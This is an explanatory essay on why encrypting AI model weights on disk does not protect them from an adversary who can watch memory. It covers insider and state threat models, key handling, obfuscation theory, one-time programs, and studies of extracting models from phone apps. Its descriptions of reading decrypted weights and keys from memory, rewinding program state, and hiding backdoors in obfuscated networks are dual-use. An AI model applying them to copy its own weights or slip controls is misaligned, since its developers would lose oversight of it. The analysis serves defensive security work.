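# Why encrypting AI model weights on disk fails against an adversary who can watch memory

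## The adversary, its powers and what it wants

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the architecture, which fixes the order and layout of the arithmetic, they determine what the model computes. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

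Developers who want to keep their weights secret usually encrypt the files that hold them. This protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, but not from someone who can watch the memory of the machine where the model runs, because the program must decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. A cloud company's staff may be able to watch that memory, as may an intelligence agency that has broken into the data centre or can give its operator orders.

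Thieves want model weights because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent to run a model on a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who has the weights needs only the hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

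### Keys and the three states of data

Encryption uses a short secret, the key, to turn a file into what looks like random bytes and to turn it back. With AES-256, a standard cipher, the key is 32 bytes long regardless of the file's size. Encryption therefore replaces a very large secret with a very small one, but someone must still guard the key and supply it each time the program starts.

Data are at rest when they are in storage, in transit when they are crossing a network, and in use when a processor is working on them, according to *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Protecting data at rest and in transit is now routine, but protecting data in use is much newer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, describes the resulting risk in *Confidential computing*,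 saying that unauthorised people could read or change data while a cloud service processes them in clear text.

### From the disk to the multiplication

A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that memory use peaked at roughly 61,900 MiB (65 GB) when a model of about 32 billion parameters was loaded from an ordinary unencrypted file, close to the 64 GB that the same calculation predicts.

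CryptoTensors is an encrypted version of Safetensors, a common file format for weights. It is a useful example because its designers published the format down to the individual fields. A model stored this way goes through six stages to produce an answer.

1. On disk, the file has a readable header and an encrypted body. The header lists the name, shape and number format of each tensor (a block of weights, typically one matrix). Each tensor has its own encryption key, and the file carries these keys too, encrypted under a single master key. The disk holds no plaintext weights, though anyone who reads the header learns a good deal about the architecture.
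2. The loader, the part of the program that reads the file, checks the header's signature and requests the master key, which may sit on a separate key server. If the request satisfies the server's policy, the server sends the key. From then on the master key is in the host machine's memory.
3. The loader decrypts the tensor keys and, with them, the tensors. Here the first plaintext weights appear, in ordinary host memory. The library keeps each decrypted tensor there so that it need not decrypt it twice. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues a tensor of 300 MiB briefly occupied nearly 900 MiB, because the encrypted bytes, the decrypted bytes and a further decrypted copy for the Python program all existed at once.
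4. The host sends the weights to the accelerator, a GPU or similar chip, across the PCIe link that joins the two. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe the traffic on this link as unencrypted in ordinary deployments.
5. The weights settle in the accelerator's own memory, again as plaintext, and stay there for as long as the service runs.
6. The accelerator reads them and multiplies. It does so on every pass through the network, and never changes them.

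The multiplication is what creates the need for plaintext. If $x$ is the list of values entering a layer and $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, each output of the multiplication is

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j.$$

A processor works this out by loading the number $W_{ij}$ into a register, multiplying it by $x_j$ and adding the product to a running sum. It could do the same with an encrypted $W_{ij}$, which is also a string of sixteen bits, but AES destroys any arithmetic relation between that string and the weight, so the sum would be meaningless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat full access to weights, inputs and outputs as a requirement of inference (running a trained model). They make an exception for homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but in 2025 they judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI services.

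Plaintext weights therefore exist from stage 3 onwards, which is early in a deployment. Zhu and colleagues loaded the encrypted 32-billion-parameter model from a mechanical hard disk in about 95 seconds. After that, as Jain and colleagues point out, one deployment may serve millions of requests while the same weights stay continuously in accelerator memory. Encryption at rest protects the stored file but not the copy in memory that the running service uses.

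### What the adversary can do

The privileged adversary has exactly three powers:

- It can read every stored file, including the encrypted weights, the program that loads them and any configuration.
- It can run the program on inputs of its own choice, as often as it likes, and see the outputs.
- It can observe memory while the program runs, both the values and the addresses at which the program reads and writes them. The record it collects is a memory trace.

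This adversary has no powers beyond those in the definition. It cannot break AES, does not start with the key, cannot get into the key server and does not tamper with the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a stronger adversary that completely controls every machine, network resource and storage bucket outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. That is probably a more realistic picture of a hostile cloud company, but an adversary does not need that much control to defeat encryption at rest, because watching memory is enough.

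The adversary's powers are also more useful in combination. Reading the files yields only ciphertext, but an adversary who also watches memory can copy the 32-byte master key at start-up and use it to decrypt them, without having to record 140 GB of weights from memory. CryptoTensors decrypts a tensor only when the program first requests it, which saves time and leaves unused weights encrypted. However, an adversary who can choose the inputs can keep sending them until the program has requested every tensor it can use.

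### Who is in that position

Software on a server runs in layers of privilege. An application runs on top of an operating system, which can normally read the application's memory. If the server hosts virtual machines, a hypervisor runs beneath their operating systems and can read the virtual machines' memory. The firmware and hardware are below the hypervisor. The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that a breach in one layer can defeat the security of the layers above it. Its list of parties who might look at data in use includes other applications on the host, the operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, service providers, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access.

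A system administrator has all three powers as part of the job. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* mentions memory inspection, disk scraping and debugging tools as things a privileged host can use against a workload. NVIDIA has an interest in emphasizing these powers because it sells hardware meant to remove them, but they are ordinary features of server administration. A hypervisor operator, working one layer below, can see much the same data without an account on the customer's virtual machine.

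A technician with no login may still have physical access to the machine. The Consortium's category of basic physical attacks includes monitoring the bus that carries data to and from memory, plugging a device into a port such as PCIe, and extracting the contents of chilled memory chips, which hold their data for a while after the power goes off. The technician can also pull out a disk. An adversary who wants to send the model chosen inputs may only need to sign up as a customer.

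An intruder starts without this access and gains it by taking over an account or machine that has it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch a case in which an intruder takes over an administrator's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, finds their key's entry in the key-management service and edits the key's policy to grant itself permission to decrypt. Control of the key policy lets the intruder decrypt the weights without breaking the cipher or looking at memory.

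A recruited insider is someone an outside organisation has bribed, blackmailed or placed in the company, and who has whatever access the job gives. A state agency may also be able to gain an operator's access by compelling the operator to share it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) accepts that attackers or insiders can ultimately bypass some traditional defences, and so calls for keeping weights encrypted in use as well. The main technology for this is confidential computing, which runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), considers even that insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

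Some attackers have less access than the privileged adversary. Jain and colleagues study attacks from, among other places, a neighbouring customer's machine and a GPU on the same interconnect. These attackers may obtain raw bytes of accelerator memory, but not the tables that record which bytes belong to which tensor. The software defence that Jain and colleagues propose takes advantage of this by scattering the weights around memory. They state that it does not protect against anyone who has fully compromised the host's operating system or hypervisor, because such an attacker can defeat any defence that relies on software layout alone. The privileged adversary is one of these stronger attackers.

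### Resources: OC1 to OC5

Attackers differ in resources as well as access. RAND grades the resources behind an operation in five levels of operational capacity, which its researchers developed with advice from experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions unchanged. Each level includes the capacities of those below it. The numbers of people, times and budgets given for the levels are rough comparisons for a single operation.

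| Level | RAND's title | Comparable effort | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
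| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million; insiders have far less | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have significant access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
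| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, with the same state resources |

An administrator, hypervisor operator or technician who steals on their own behalf is an insider, and RAND puts insiders at OC3. They have less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, but they have access that the syndicate lacks. RAND's definition refers to insiders within the organisation under attack, which for weights would mean the AI company. An employee of the company's cloud provider doesn't work for the company but has an insider's access to its weights, so OC3 still seems the right category.

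Intruders can come from any level of the scale. An amateur at OC1 who finds a working administrator password has the same three powers as a state for as long as the password works. Attackers at higher levels are more likely to gain those powers against a careful defender. An insider recruited by an intelligence service belongs at OC4 or OC5, as part of that service's operation. An agency that compels an operator to cooperate also belongs at one of those levels, because both definitions count legal cover among the attacker's resources. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and reserves OC5 for the handful of operations those nations care about most.

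Two cases fit the scale less well. One is a state that targets companies on its own soil. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and its researchers warn that companies will find protection significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. The other is a cloud company that turns on its own customer as a matter of policy, which the definitions do not mention. Such a company starts with total access to the host, and its grade would depend on how much it chose to spend.

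### The exact weights, a working copy, and the users' text

An adversary with these powers might want the exact weights, bit for bit. It might equally be content with a working copy, meaning anything that lets it run the model independently, whether or not it contains the original weights. A small piece of algebra shows how far apart the two can be. Take two successive layers that compute $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ applies the same simple function to each entry of a list separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the entries of a list, so that its transpose $P^{T}$ puts them back in order. Since $\sigma$ treats every entry alike, it makes no difference whether the shuffling happens before or after it, and

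$$(W_2P^{T})\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^{T}P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

The matrices $PW_1$ and $W_2P^{T}$ differ from $W_1$ and $W_2$ but give the same output for every input, up to rounding error. With 1,000 entries between the layers, there are 1,000 factorial ways to shuffle them, and a thief has little reason to prefer one version over another.

If a defence hides the original weights but the adversary can still take a program that does the same job and run it on its own hardware, the developer has lost control of the model. The exact weights have some additional value because the adversary can train them further or study them with standard tools, which may be difficult with a scrambled program. RAND's scope covers both cases because it includes the theft, copying and mimicry of weights.

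An adversary may want the users' inputs and outputs instead, as an agency might if it cared about what people ask a model and not about the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of the model and the secrecy of users' data as independent aims, since a system may achieve either without the other, and users' data take different paths through it than the weights do. Encrypting a weight file does not protect what users type, so whether that encryption fails matters only for the exact weights and the working copy.

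### Two weaker adversaries

The designers of encrypted file formats generally have a different adversary in mind. Zhu and colleagues assume someone who has the complete model file and can copy, inspect and reverse-engineer it with any available tool, but who does not have the keys. They also assume that the key server is trustworthy and leave its protection out of scope. Encryption at rest protects the weights from a thief who has only the disk, and it added just 178 KB to the file for the 32-billion-parameter model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note one remaining danger, which is that the thief could keep the ciphertext and decrypt it later if someone compromised the key server or found a way to break the cipher.

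A customer whose only access to the model is through an API, the interface a provider sells access to, can choose inputs but do nothing else. Disk encryption is irrelevant to this customer, who never sees the file. RAND lists two remaining routes, which are model extraction (working out the parameters from the outputs) and model distillation (training another model to imitate the outputs). The experts RAND consulted agreed mainly on how uncertain it was whether such AI-specific attacks were feasible. The provider can also log the customer's requests, limit them or cut them off. The customer sees only what comes out after the last layer, while the privileged adversary can submit the same prompt and read from memory the values entering and leaving each layer, as well as the weight matrix that turned one into the other.

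## The argument in principle: what theory says about hiding a program from whoever runs it

Cryptographers define security through a game between an adversary and a challenger who holds the secrets. The rules specify what the adversary sees and what counts as a win. A scheme is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power wins noticeably more often than by chance. A proof for one game does not carry over to a game where the adversary sees more.

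### The game with and without a memory trace

The usual game for encryption has four steps.

1. The challenger picks a random key.
2. The adversary picks two messages of the same length. Here they are two sets of weights, $W_0$ and $W_1$.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to choose $b$, which is 0 or 1, encrypts $W_b$ and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses $b$.

The adversary may also ask for encryptions of other messages along the way. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the scheme is secure if

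$$\left|\Pr[\text{the guess is right}]-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

is negligible, meaning too small for any feasible number of attempts to exploit. Standard ways of using AES meet this condition, assuming that AES output looks random to anyone without the key. The proof is a recipe for conversion: it turns any adversary that wins the game into a method for breaking AES.

In the privileged adversary's version of the game, the adversary also runs the program after step 3 on inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ of its choice, and receives the output and the memory trace $\tau_i$ of each run. The two sets of weights, $W_0$ and $W_1$, must now compute the same function, as the original and shuffled matrices of the previous section do. Otherwise the adversary could tell them apart from the outputs, however good the encryption.

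The adversary still wins every time. The program has to load the weights to multiply by them, so they appear in $\tau_1$, and the adversary compares them with $W_0$ and $W_1$. This strategy never uses the ciphertext, so it would work equally well if the challenger replaced AES with a one-time pad, which no amount of computing power can break. The conversion in the proof therefore cannot turn this adversary into a method for breaking the cipher. The proof remains correct for the game without the trace.

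A thief wants more than to win a guessing game, so the adversary also wins by producing a working copy that gives the same answers as the model on nearly all inputs. The weights in the trace are enough to make that copy, as are the key, the encrypted file and the loader together.

### Where the program gets its key

Developers can choose how the key reaches the program, and the choice makes a difference to weaker attackers.

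The simplest arrangement stores the key in a file beside the weights or as a constant in the program. The adversary can then read the key without tracing the program or even running it, and so can a thief who has only the disk. Encrypting the key under a second key leaves the same problem of where to store the second key.

A program can instead compute the key at start-up, perhaps from scattered constants and the machine's serial number, so that a search of the disk finds no key. However, the program contains every step of the computation, and the adversary can run it and read the result from memory without understanding the steps. The serial number does not help, because the adversary is watching the machine it belongs to. White-box cryptography is designed to decrypt without the key appearing in memory in recognisable form. Researchers have broken the published white-box versions of AES,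 and even an unbroken one would write the decrypted weights to memory.

A passphrase that an administrator types at start-up is not stored on disk, so it protects the weights if someone steals the machine while it is switched off. But the program turns the passphrase into a key, and AES-256 expands that key into 240 bytes of working values that stay in memory during decryption. An adversary who can watch memory only has to wait for the next start-up to read them. If the operator automates typing the passphrase so that the service can restart at night, it is in a file again.

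A remote key server can check who is asking for the key, log the request and refuse it. This helps against an intruder who asks from an unauthorized machine, but not against a privileged adversary who is watching the machine where the genuine program makes a valid request. An encrypted connection protects the key only until it reaches the program's memory, where the adversary can read it. If the developer later revokes the key, the server will refuse to supply it at the next start-up, but it cannot recall a copy that the adversary has already made.

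A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations with them. If the module releases the key to the host, the outcome is the same as with a key server. If it keeps the key and decrypts the file itself, the adversary never obtains the key. This helps, because the same key might open old backups and later versions of the model. But the module still returns decrypted weights to the host's memory. To keep the weights hidden, it would also have to do the multiplications, which would make it an accelerator with protected memory.

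In all five arrangements, the decrypted weights end up in memory that the adversary can read. The arrangements differ in whether the adversary also gets the key and in who else could steal it.

### What encryption at rest does protect

Most copies of a model's weights are not in use. Disks fail and go back to the manufacturer, backups sit in another building, and a configuration mistake can open a storage bucket to the public. In each case, someone could obtain the file without the machine that runs the model. The adversary in the original game is in the same position, so the proof of security applies, but only if the key is stored somewhere else. Encryption does not protect a backup that includes the key file.

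Encryption also lets a developer destroy copies it cannot reach. If the developer deletes every copy of the key, the ciphertexts left on old tapes and discarded disks become useless. Encryption also leaves fewer places to defend. A company that stores weights in a hundred locations and loads them on ten machines can concentrate on those machines and the key server.

### Three ways out

The argument against encryption at rest rests on three premises: the program decrypts the weights, the adversary can see the memory where it does so, and the adversary can use what it sees there. A defence has to make at least one of these false.

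*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) traces the idea of hiding memory to proposals by Best in 1979 and Kent in 1980 for a physically shielded processor with a secret key in read-only memory. The processor fetches an encrypted instruction, decrypts it inside the shield and executes it. Goldreich and Ostrovsky later took up this design to protect software. As *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens* recounts, their approach used oblivious RAM, which rearranges memory accesses so that the sequence of addresses reveals nothing. Encrypting the values in memory would not be enough, because a trace also contains addresses.

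In 2008, Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that the shielded processor was practical, because it still seemed too expensive nearly thirty years after the first proposals and too complex to check thoroughly. They also worried about side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing or power consumption. The secret key takes part in every step, so a single leak of the key would undo all the protection. Today's trusted execution environments follow the same general plan.

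A developer can also avoid decrypting the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows a host to compute on encrypted weights, but the answers come out encrypted too. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, explains that this rules out using homomorphic encryption to publish a program that anyone can run, because a person without the decryption key cannot read the output. The same property helps a developer who fears theft, because an adversary who copies the entire encrypted model cannot read its answers.

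The remaining option is obfuscation, which leaves the program visible but tries to make it unintelligible. It has to cover the whole model, because even a perfectly obfuscated loader outputs decrypted weights.

### Virtual black-box obfuscation

The most ambitious goal is to make reading a program no more useful than running it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012; first version 2001) defines this goal precisely and calls it virtual black-box obfuscation.

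Call the obfuscator $O$ and the program $P$. Let $A$ be any efficient attacker who reads the obfuscated code $O(P)$ and tries to answer some yes-or-no question about $P$. The definition demands that for every $A$ there is an efficient simulator $S$ that does equally well without seeing any code. The simulator may only choose inputs for $P$ and look at the outputs. In symbols,

$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(P))=1]-\Pr[S^{P}(1^{|P|})=1]\Big|\le \text{a negligible amount},$$

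where the superscript $P$ stands for running $P$ as a sealed box and $1^{|P|}$ tells the simulator how large the program is.

Barak gives the example of a program that prints a credit card number whenever its input is 0. The obfuscated version must print it too, because obfuscation may not change what a program does. In another example, the number appears only in a comment, which doesn't affect what the program does, so the obfuscated code must not reveal it.

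Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs. Their proof builds a program that behaves in a special way when someone feeds it its own code. Pick two long random strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and define

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad D(Q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } Q(\alpha)=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

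The input to $D$ is itself a program, $Q$, which $D$ runs on $\alpha$.

Someone who can run $C$ and $D$ but see only their inputs and outputs cannot tell $C$ from a program that always outputs 0. With 128-bit strings, each guess at $\alpha$ has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being right, so in practice $C$ answers 0 every time. $D$ also answers 0, because someone who doesn't know $\beta$ can't write a program that outputs it.

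Someone who has the obfuscated code of both programs, $C'$ and $D'$, can give $C'$ to $D'$ as input. Since $C'$ still returns $\beta$ on input $\alpha$, $D'$ outputs 1. With an always-zero program in place of $C$, the output would be 0. Having the code therefore lets this person distinguish $C$ from the always-zero program, which they could not do by running the sealed boxes. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the test depends only on what $C'$ does, and an obfuscator has to preserve that.

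Two steps complete the proof. The first merges $C$ and $D$ into a single program with an extra input bit that selects between them. The second adapts the proof to circuits, the fixed networks of logic gates that theorists use to model programs. A circuit accepts inputs of one fixed size, and the obfuscated code may be too big to fit, so $D$ is changed to output the bits of $\alpha$ in encrypted form and compute single gates on encrypted bits. The attacker can then work through $C'$ one gate at a time. A variant of $D$ that outputs the secrets instead of 1 gives the stronger result that Barak describes: there is a program whose source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, but nobody can efficiently recover that source code just by running the program.

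*Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends the impossibility result to programs obfuscated as quantum states, even though an observer cannot freely copy or inspect such states.

These programs are contrived, and the theorem rules out only a method that would work for every program. Some narrow classes of program do have black-box obfuscations, as *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) notes. One is the class of point functions, which accept a single input and reject all others, like a password check. A password check can store a scrambled value, or hash, of the password and compare hashes, so that someone who reads the code can still only guess passwords one by one. This works because almost every run returns the same uninformative "no". A language model returns an informative answer to almost every prompt, so this method does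 not transfer to it. The theorem does not settle whether some other method could hide a particular trained model.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their proof does not rule out. It requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient attacker can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

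This matches the adjusted security game, in which the two sets of weights also had to compute the same function. Suppose a developer uses only whole-number arithmetic, so that shuffling the entries between two layers leaves the outputs unchanged. The developer then obfuscates the entire model with iO and stores only the result. An adversary who reads everything in memory still cannot tell whether the developer started from the original matrices or the shuffled ones.

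How much iO hides depends on which other programs compute the same function. If the only programs equivalent to a network were shuffled copies of it, an obfuscator that output one of those copies at random would satisfy the definition, and the adversary would hold weights as useful as the originals. Padding the network with unused gates before obfuscating it strengthens the guarantee by enlarging the set of equivalent programs.

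With enough padding, iO is at least as good as any other obfuscator. Let $O$ be another obfuscator, and pad $P$ to the size of $O(P)$. The padded $P$ and $O(P)$ have the same size and function, so an attacker cannot distinguish $iO(P)$ from $iO(O(P))$. Anyone who holds $O(P)$ can apply iO to it, so an attacker learns nothing from $iO(P)$ that they could not learn from $O(P)$. This guarantee is only relative to other obfuscators. If every obfuscated version of a model leaks some fact about its weights, the iO version may leak it too.

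For over a decade nobody knew how to build such an obfuscator. Garg and others published the first candidate in 2013. According to Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, every construction before theirs relied on new mathematical assumptions that its designers had introduced for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of these. The 2020 construction relies on four assumptions with longer histories:

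- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Take a secret list of numbers $s$ and a random matrix $A$, and publish $A$ together with $sA+e$, where $e$ is a list of small random errors and all arithmetic is modulo a prime. The result looks like random numbers to anyone who does not know $s$.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN).** The setting is the same, but most entries of $e$ are zero and the few others can be of any size.
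- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** Some function stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- **SXDH.** In two suitable algebraic groups, joined by a map that combines an element of each, someone who sees $g^x$ and $g^y$ cannot tell $g^{xy}$ from a random element.

Earlier work had shown that three of these, all except LPN, would suffice for iO if cryptographers could also build a pseudorandom generator whose seed is partly public and whose output requires only very simple arithmetic (polynomials of degree two) in the private part. Jain, Lin and Sahai built this generator by using LPN to mask the seed. The mask introduces errors, but they are few enough that the seed can include a compact table of corrections.

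The theorem requires these problems to be hard even for attackers with much more time than cryptographers usually assume. It also depends on SXDH, which fails if someone can compute discrete logarithms. Barak notes that quantum computers could break discrete-logarithm systems, while no quantum attack on LWE is known. A state that copied an obfuscated model could therefore keep the copy until it had a quantum computer large enough to attack the obfuscation.

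If iO exists, virtual black-box obfuscation is more limited than the 2001 proof suggested. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) showed in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* that it then fails for whole families of ordinary cryptographic functions when the attacker holds some related extra information. The families include all pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Such functions are a basic component of encryption, so the result bears directly on hiding keys in software.

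The size of the obfuscated program is a separate obstacle. The theorems guarantee only that it grows as some polynomial in the original's size, which can still be enormous. In a survey written mostly in 2014, Barak described the one implementation he knew of, which turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into a 31 GB program. That implementation used an older construction, so it doesn't indicate the best that is possible now, but it shows how far the field was from obfuscating a large model. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers by long multiplication takes over a thousand gates, and a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 billion multiplications for each token.

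### Functions that their own outputs give away

No obfuscation can protect a function that someone can learn by running it, because the obfuscated program must still give the right answers and an attacker can learn from those answers. The definition of a virtual black box explicitly allows for this by letting the simulator query the program as often as it has time for.

An easy example is a single layer that computes $y=Wx$ with no further processing. If $x$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the output is column $j$ of $W$. With 1,000 entries in $x$, whoever runs the program can recover the whole matrix in 1,000 runs, and disguising the code cannot prevent this.

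Pseudorandom functions are at the other extreme, because their outputs on any feasible number of inputs do not help anyone predict the output on a new input. A language model lies between the two. Its many layers make exact recovery much harder than in the example, but its outputs are far from random, and an adversary can train another model on them. This is easier with an obfuscated copy than through an API, because the adversary collects the outputs on its own hardware, where the provider cannot see it.

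### What happens when a neural network is the program

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues describe how to apply iO to a neural network. They convert the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, rounding each input to its $k$ most significant bits, then obfuscate the circuit with iO and convert the result back into a neural network.

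Rounding makes the circuit slightly inaccurate. For a network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1, the error in this first conversion is at most $L/2^k$, where $L$ limits how fast the output can change with the input. With $L=1000$ and $k=20$, the error is below 0.001. Converting back adds another small error. The paper proves that size and running time stay polynomial throughout, provided iO exists, and describes a similar procedure for language models.

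The result is an ordinary neural network whose weights anyone can print out, but those weights describe an obfuscated circuit rather than the trained matrices. An adversary who traced this network's memory would see plaintext numbers and still not have the original weights. Plaintext in memory therefore defeats encryption at rest, but not every conceivable defence.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that obfuscation reduces an adversary from white-box access, in which it sees the architecture and weights, to "roughly speaking black-box access". It would also prevent others from reusing parts of the network as a starting point for new models, a real loss to a thief who wants to train the model further. But near-black-box access is what an ideal virtual black box would provide, and their construction uses iO, which guarantees less. They acknowledge that obfuscation does not protect against attacks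 that work through inputs and outputs, such as testing whether a particular record was in the training data. Their main theorem also implies a risk to honest recipients, who could not detect a backdoor that the supplier had planted before obfuscating.

They also suggest that companies could hand out obfuscated models and save on computing, since users would run the models on their own machines. The central difficulty for a company that wants to keep control of its model is that an obfuscated model is a working copy by design, so an adversary who finds it on a server can take it away and run it. Even perfect obfuscation, which would protect the exact weights, would not prevent this.

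### Copying, rewinding and unlimited runs

A developer who accepts that the adversary can run the model might still try to limit its use. The program could count its runs and stop after a thousand, or delete itself on a fixed date.

Software alone cannot enforce such a limit because, as Goldwasser and colleagues observe, anyone can copy a piece of software and run the copy. The counter is a number in memory or on disk, so the adversary can save the program's complete state while the counter is at zero, run the program, and then restore the saved state, counter included. Obfuscating or encrypting the counter doesn't prevent this, since the adversary can restore the old bytes without knowing what they mean. A program that checks the clock gets the time from the machine, and the adversary controls what the machine reports.

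Rewinding also helps the adversary in the middle of a run. Suppose a model is partway through a conversation and its program is designed to shut down after three suspicious requests. The adversary saves the state, tries a request, looks at the response, then restores the state and tries a different request. Restoring the state also resets the count of suspicious requests to its saved value, so the count never reaches three. The adversary can also start a hundred copies from the same saved state and give each a different input.

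To get round this, Goldwasser and colleagues combined software with a very simple hardware memory device. Their one-time program runs on one input of the user's choice and reveals only the result. The device holds two keys, $k_0$ and $k_1$. When the user supplies a bit $b$, the device outputs $k_b$ and then permanently stops responding.

The software part builds on a technique called a garbled circuit. Each wire in the circuit has two random-looking keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Each gate is a small encrypted table, and one key from each input wire together open exactly one entry, which contains a key for the output wire. The memory devices give the user one key for each input bit, and the user works through the gates to the answer. Running the circuit on a different input, even from a copy of the software, would require keys that the devices no longer give out.

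This design tolerates an unusually powerful observer. The user can read and modify all the software. Goldwasser and colleagues even allow every memory cell that the device touches to leak at once. They assume only that untouched cells stay secret and that nobody can reset the single bit recording that the device has been used. The device never touches a key that the user did not choose, so that key stays secret. The shielded processor uses its secret key all the time, so the same leakage would expose it.

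The scheme would be extremely wasteful for a large model. Each run needs a new garbled circuit with a table for every gate, and a new pair of keys for every bit of input. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens would use up 17,000 pairs of keys to produce one more token. The hardware has also been a problem. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, explains that the devices in the theory do not exist as products, and describes an attempt to build one-time programs with hardware already in phones and cloud services.

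A remote server could take the place of the device. The program would answer a prompt only if the developer had digitally signed that exact prompt. Saving and restoring the program's state would then only let the adversary rerun prompts that had already been signed. In ordinary software, though, the adversary can find the instruction that checks the signature and delete it, so the scheme needs an obfuscator strong enough to make the check inseparable from the model. The developer would also have to approve every prompt, much as it does when it runs the model itself and sells access through an API.

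## Field studies of encrypted models in phone apps

Many phone apps contain machine-learning models that run on the phone, for instance to read an identity card or find a face in a picture. Anyone who installs such an app on their own phone can become a privileged adversary. They can unpack the app, read its files and run it on any input. After removing the operating system's restrictions (rooting or jailbreaking the phone), they can also watch the app's memory. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider it realistic to assume that attackers run apps on their own modified devices in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models. Watching a model run on a stranger's phone is harder, but a thief rarely needs to, because the app store supplies the same model to everyone.

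### Screening 46,753 apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), presented at USENIX Security in 2021, is the founding study of how apps protect their models. Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 12,711 Android apps from Google Play and 34,042 from two Chinese stores, choosing new, trending or recently updated ones. Their screening program unpacked each app and searched its compiled code for words such as "tensorflow" and "lstm", which indicate machine-learning libraries. It then looked for model files by name, folder and size.

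To decide whether a file was encrypted, the program measured the entropy of its bytes,

$$H=-\sum_{b=0}^{255}p_b\log_2 p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of bytes that have the value $b$. An encrypted file contains all 256 values about equally often, so $H$ is close to its maximum of 8. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which also score highly. In a check on 438 apps whose contents they already knew, the program missed 30 of the 219 machine-learning apps and raised no false alarms.

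The screening found 1,468 apps with models on the device, about 3% of the total. Of these, 602 apps (41%) did not encrypt their models, so anyone could copy them from the app package. Encryption was more common in China, where 66% of the machine-learning apps in the largest sample used it, compared with 26% on Google Play. Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection, so the 41% includes apps that obscured the model or stored it in an unusual format.

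*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes a later study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Attacks on the app packages succeeded for about 49% of models. For the rest, an attacker would have needed another method, such as reading memory.

### Recovering protected models at run time

Sun and colleagues tested 82 of the 866 apps that encrypted their models. They picked 23 at random from the 47 on Google Play, and chose 59 Chinese apps for variety and for the popularity of their models. They used a second program to run each app on their own phone and search its memory for a decrypted model.

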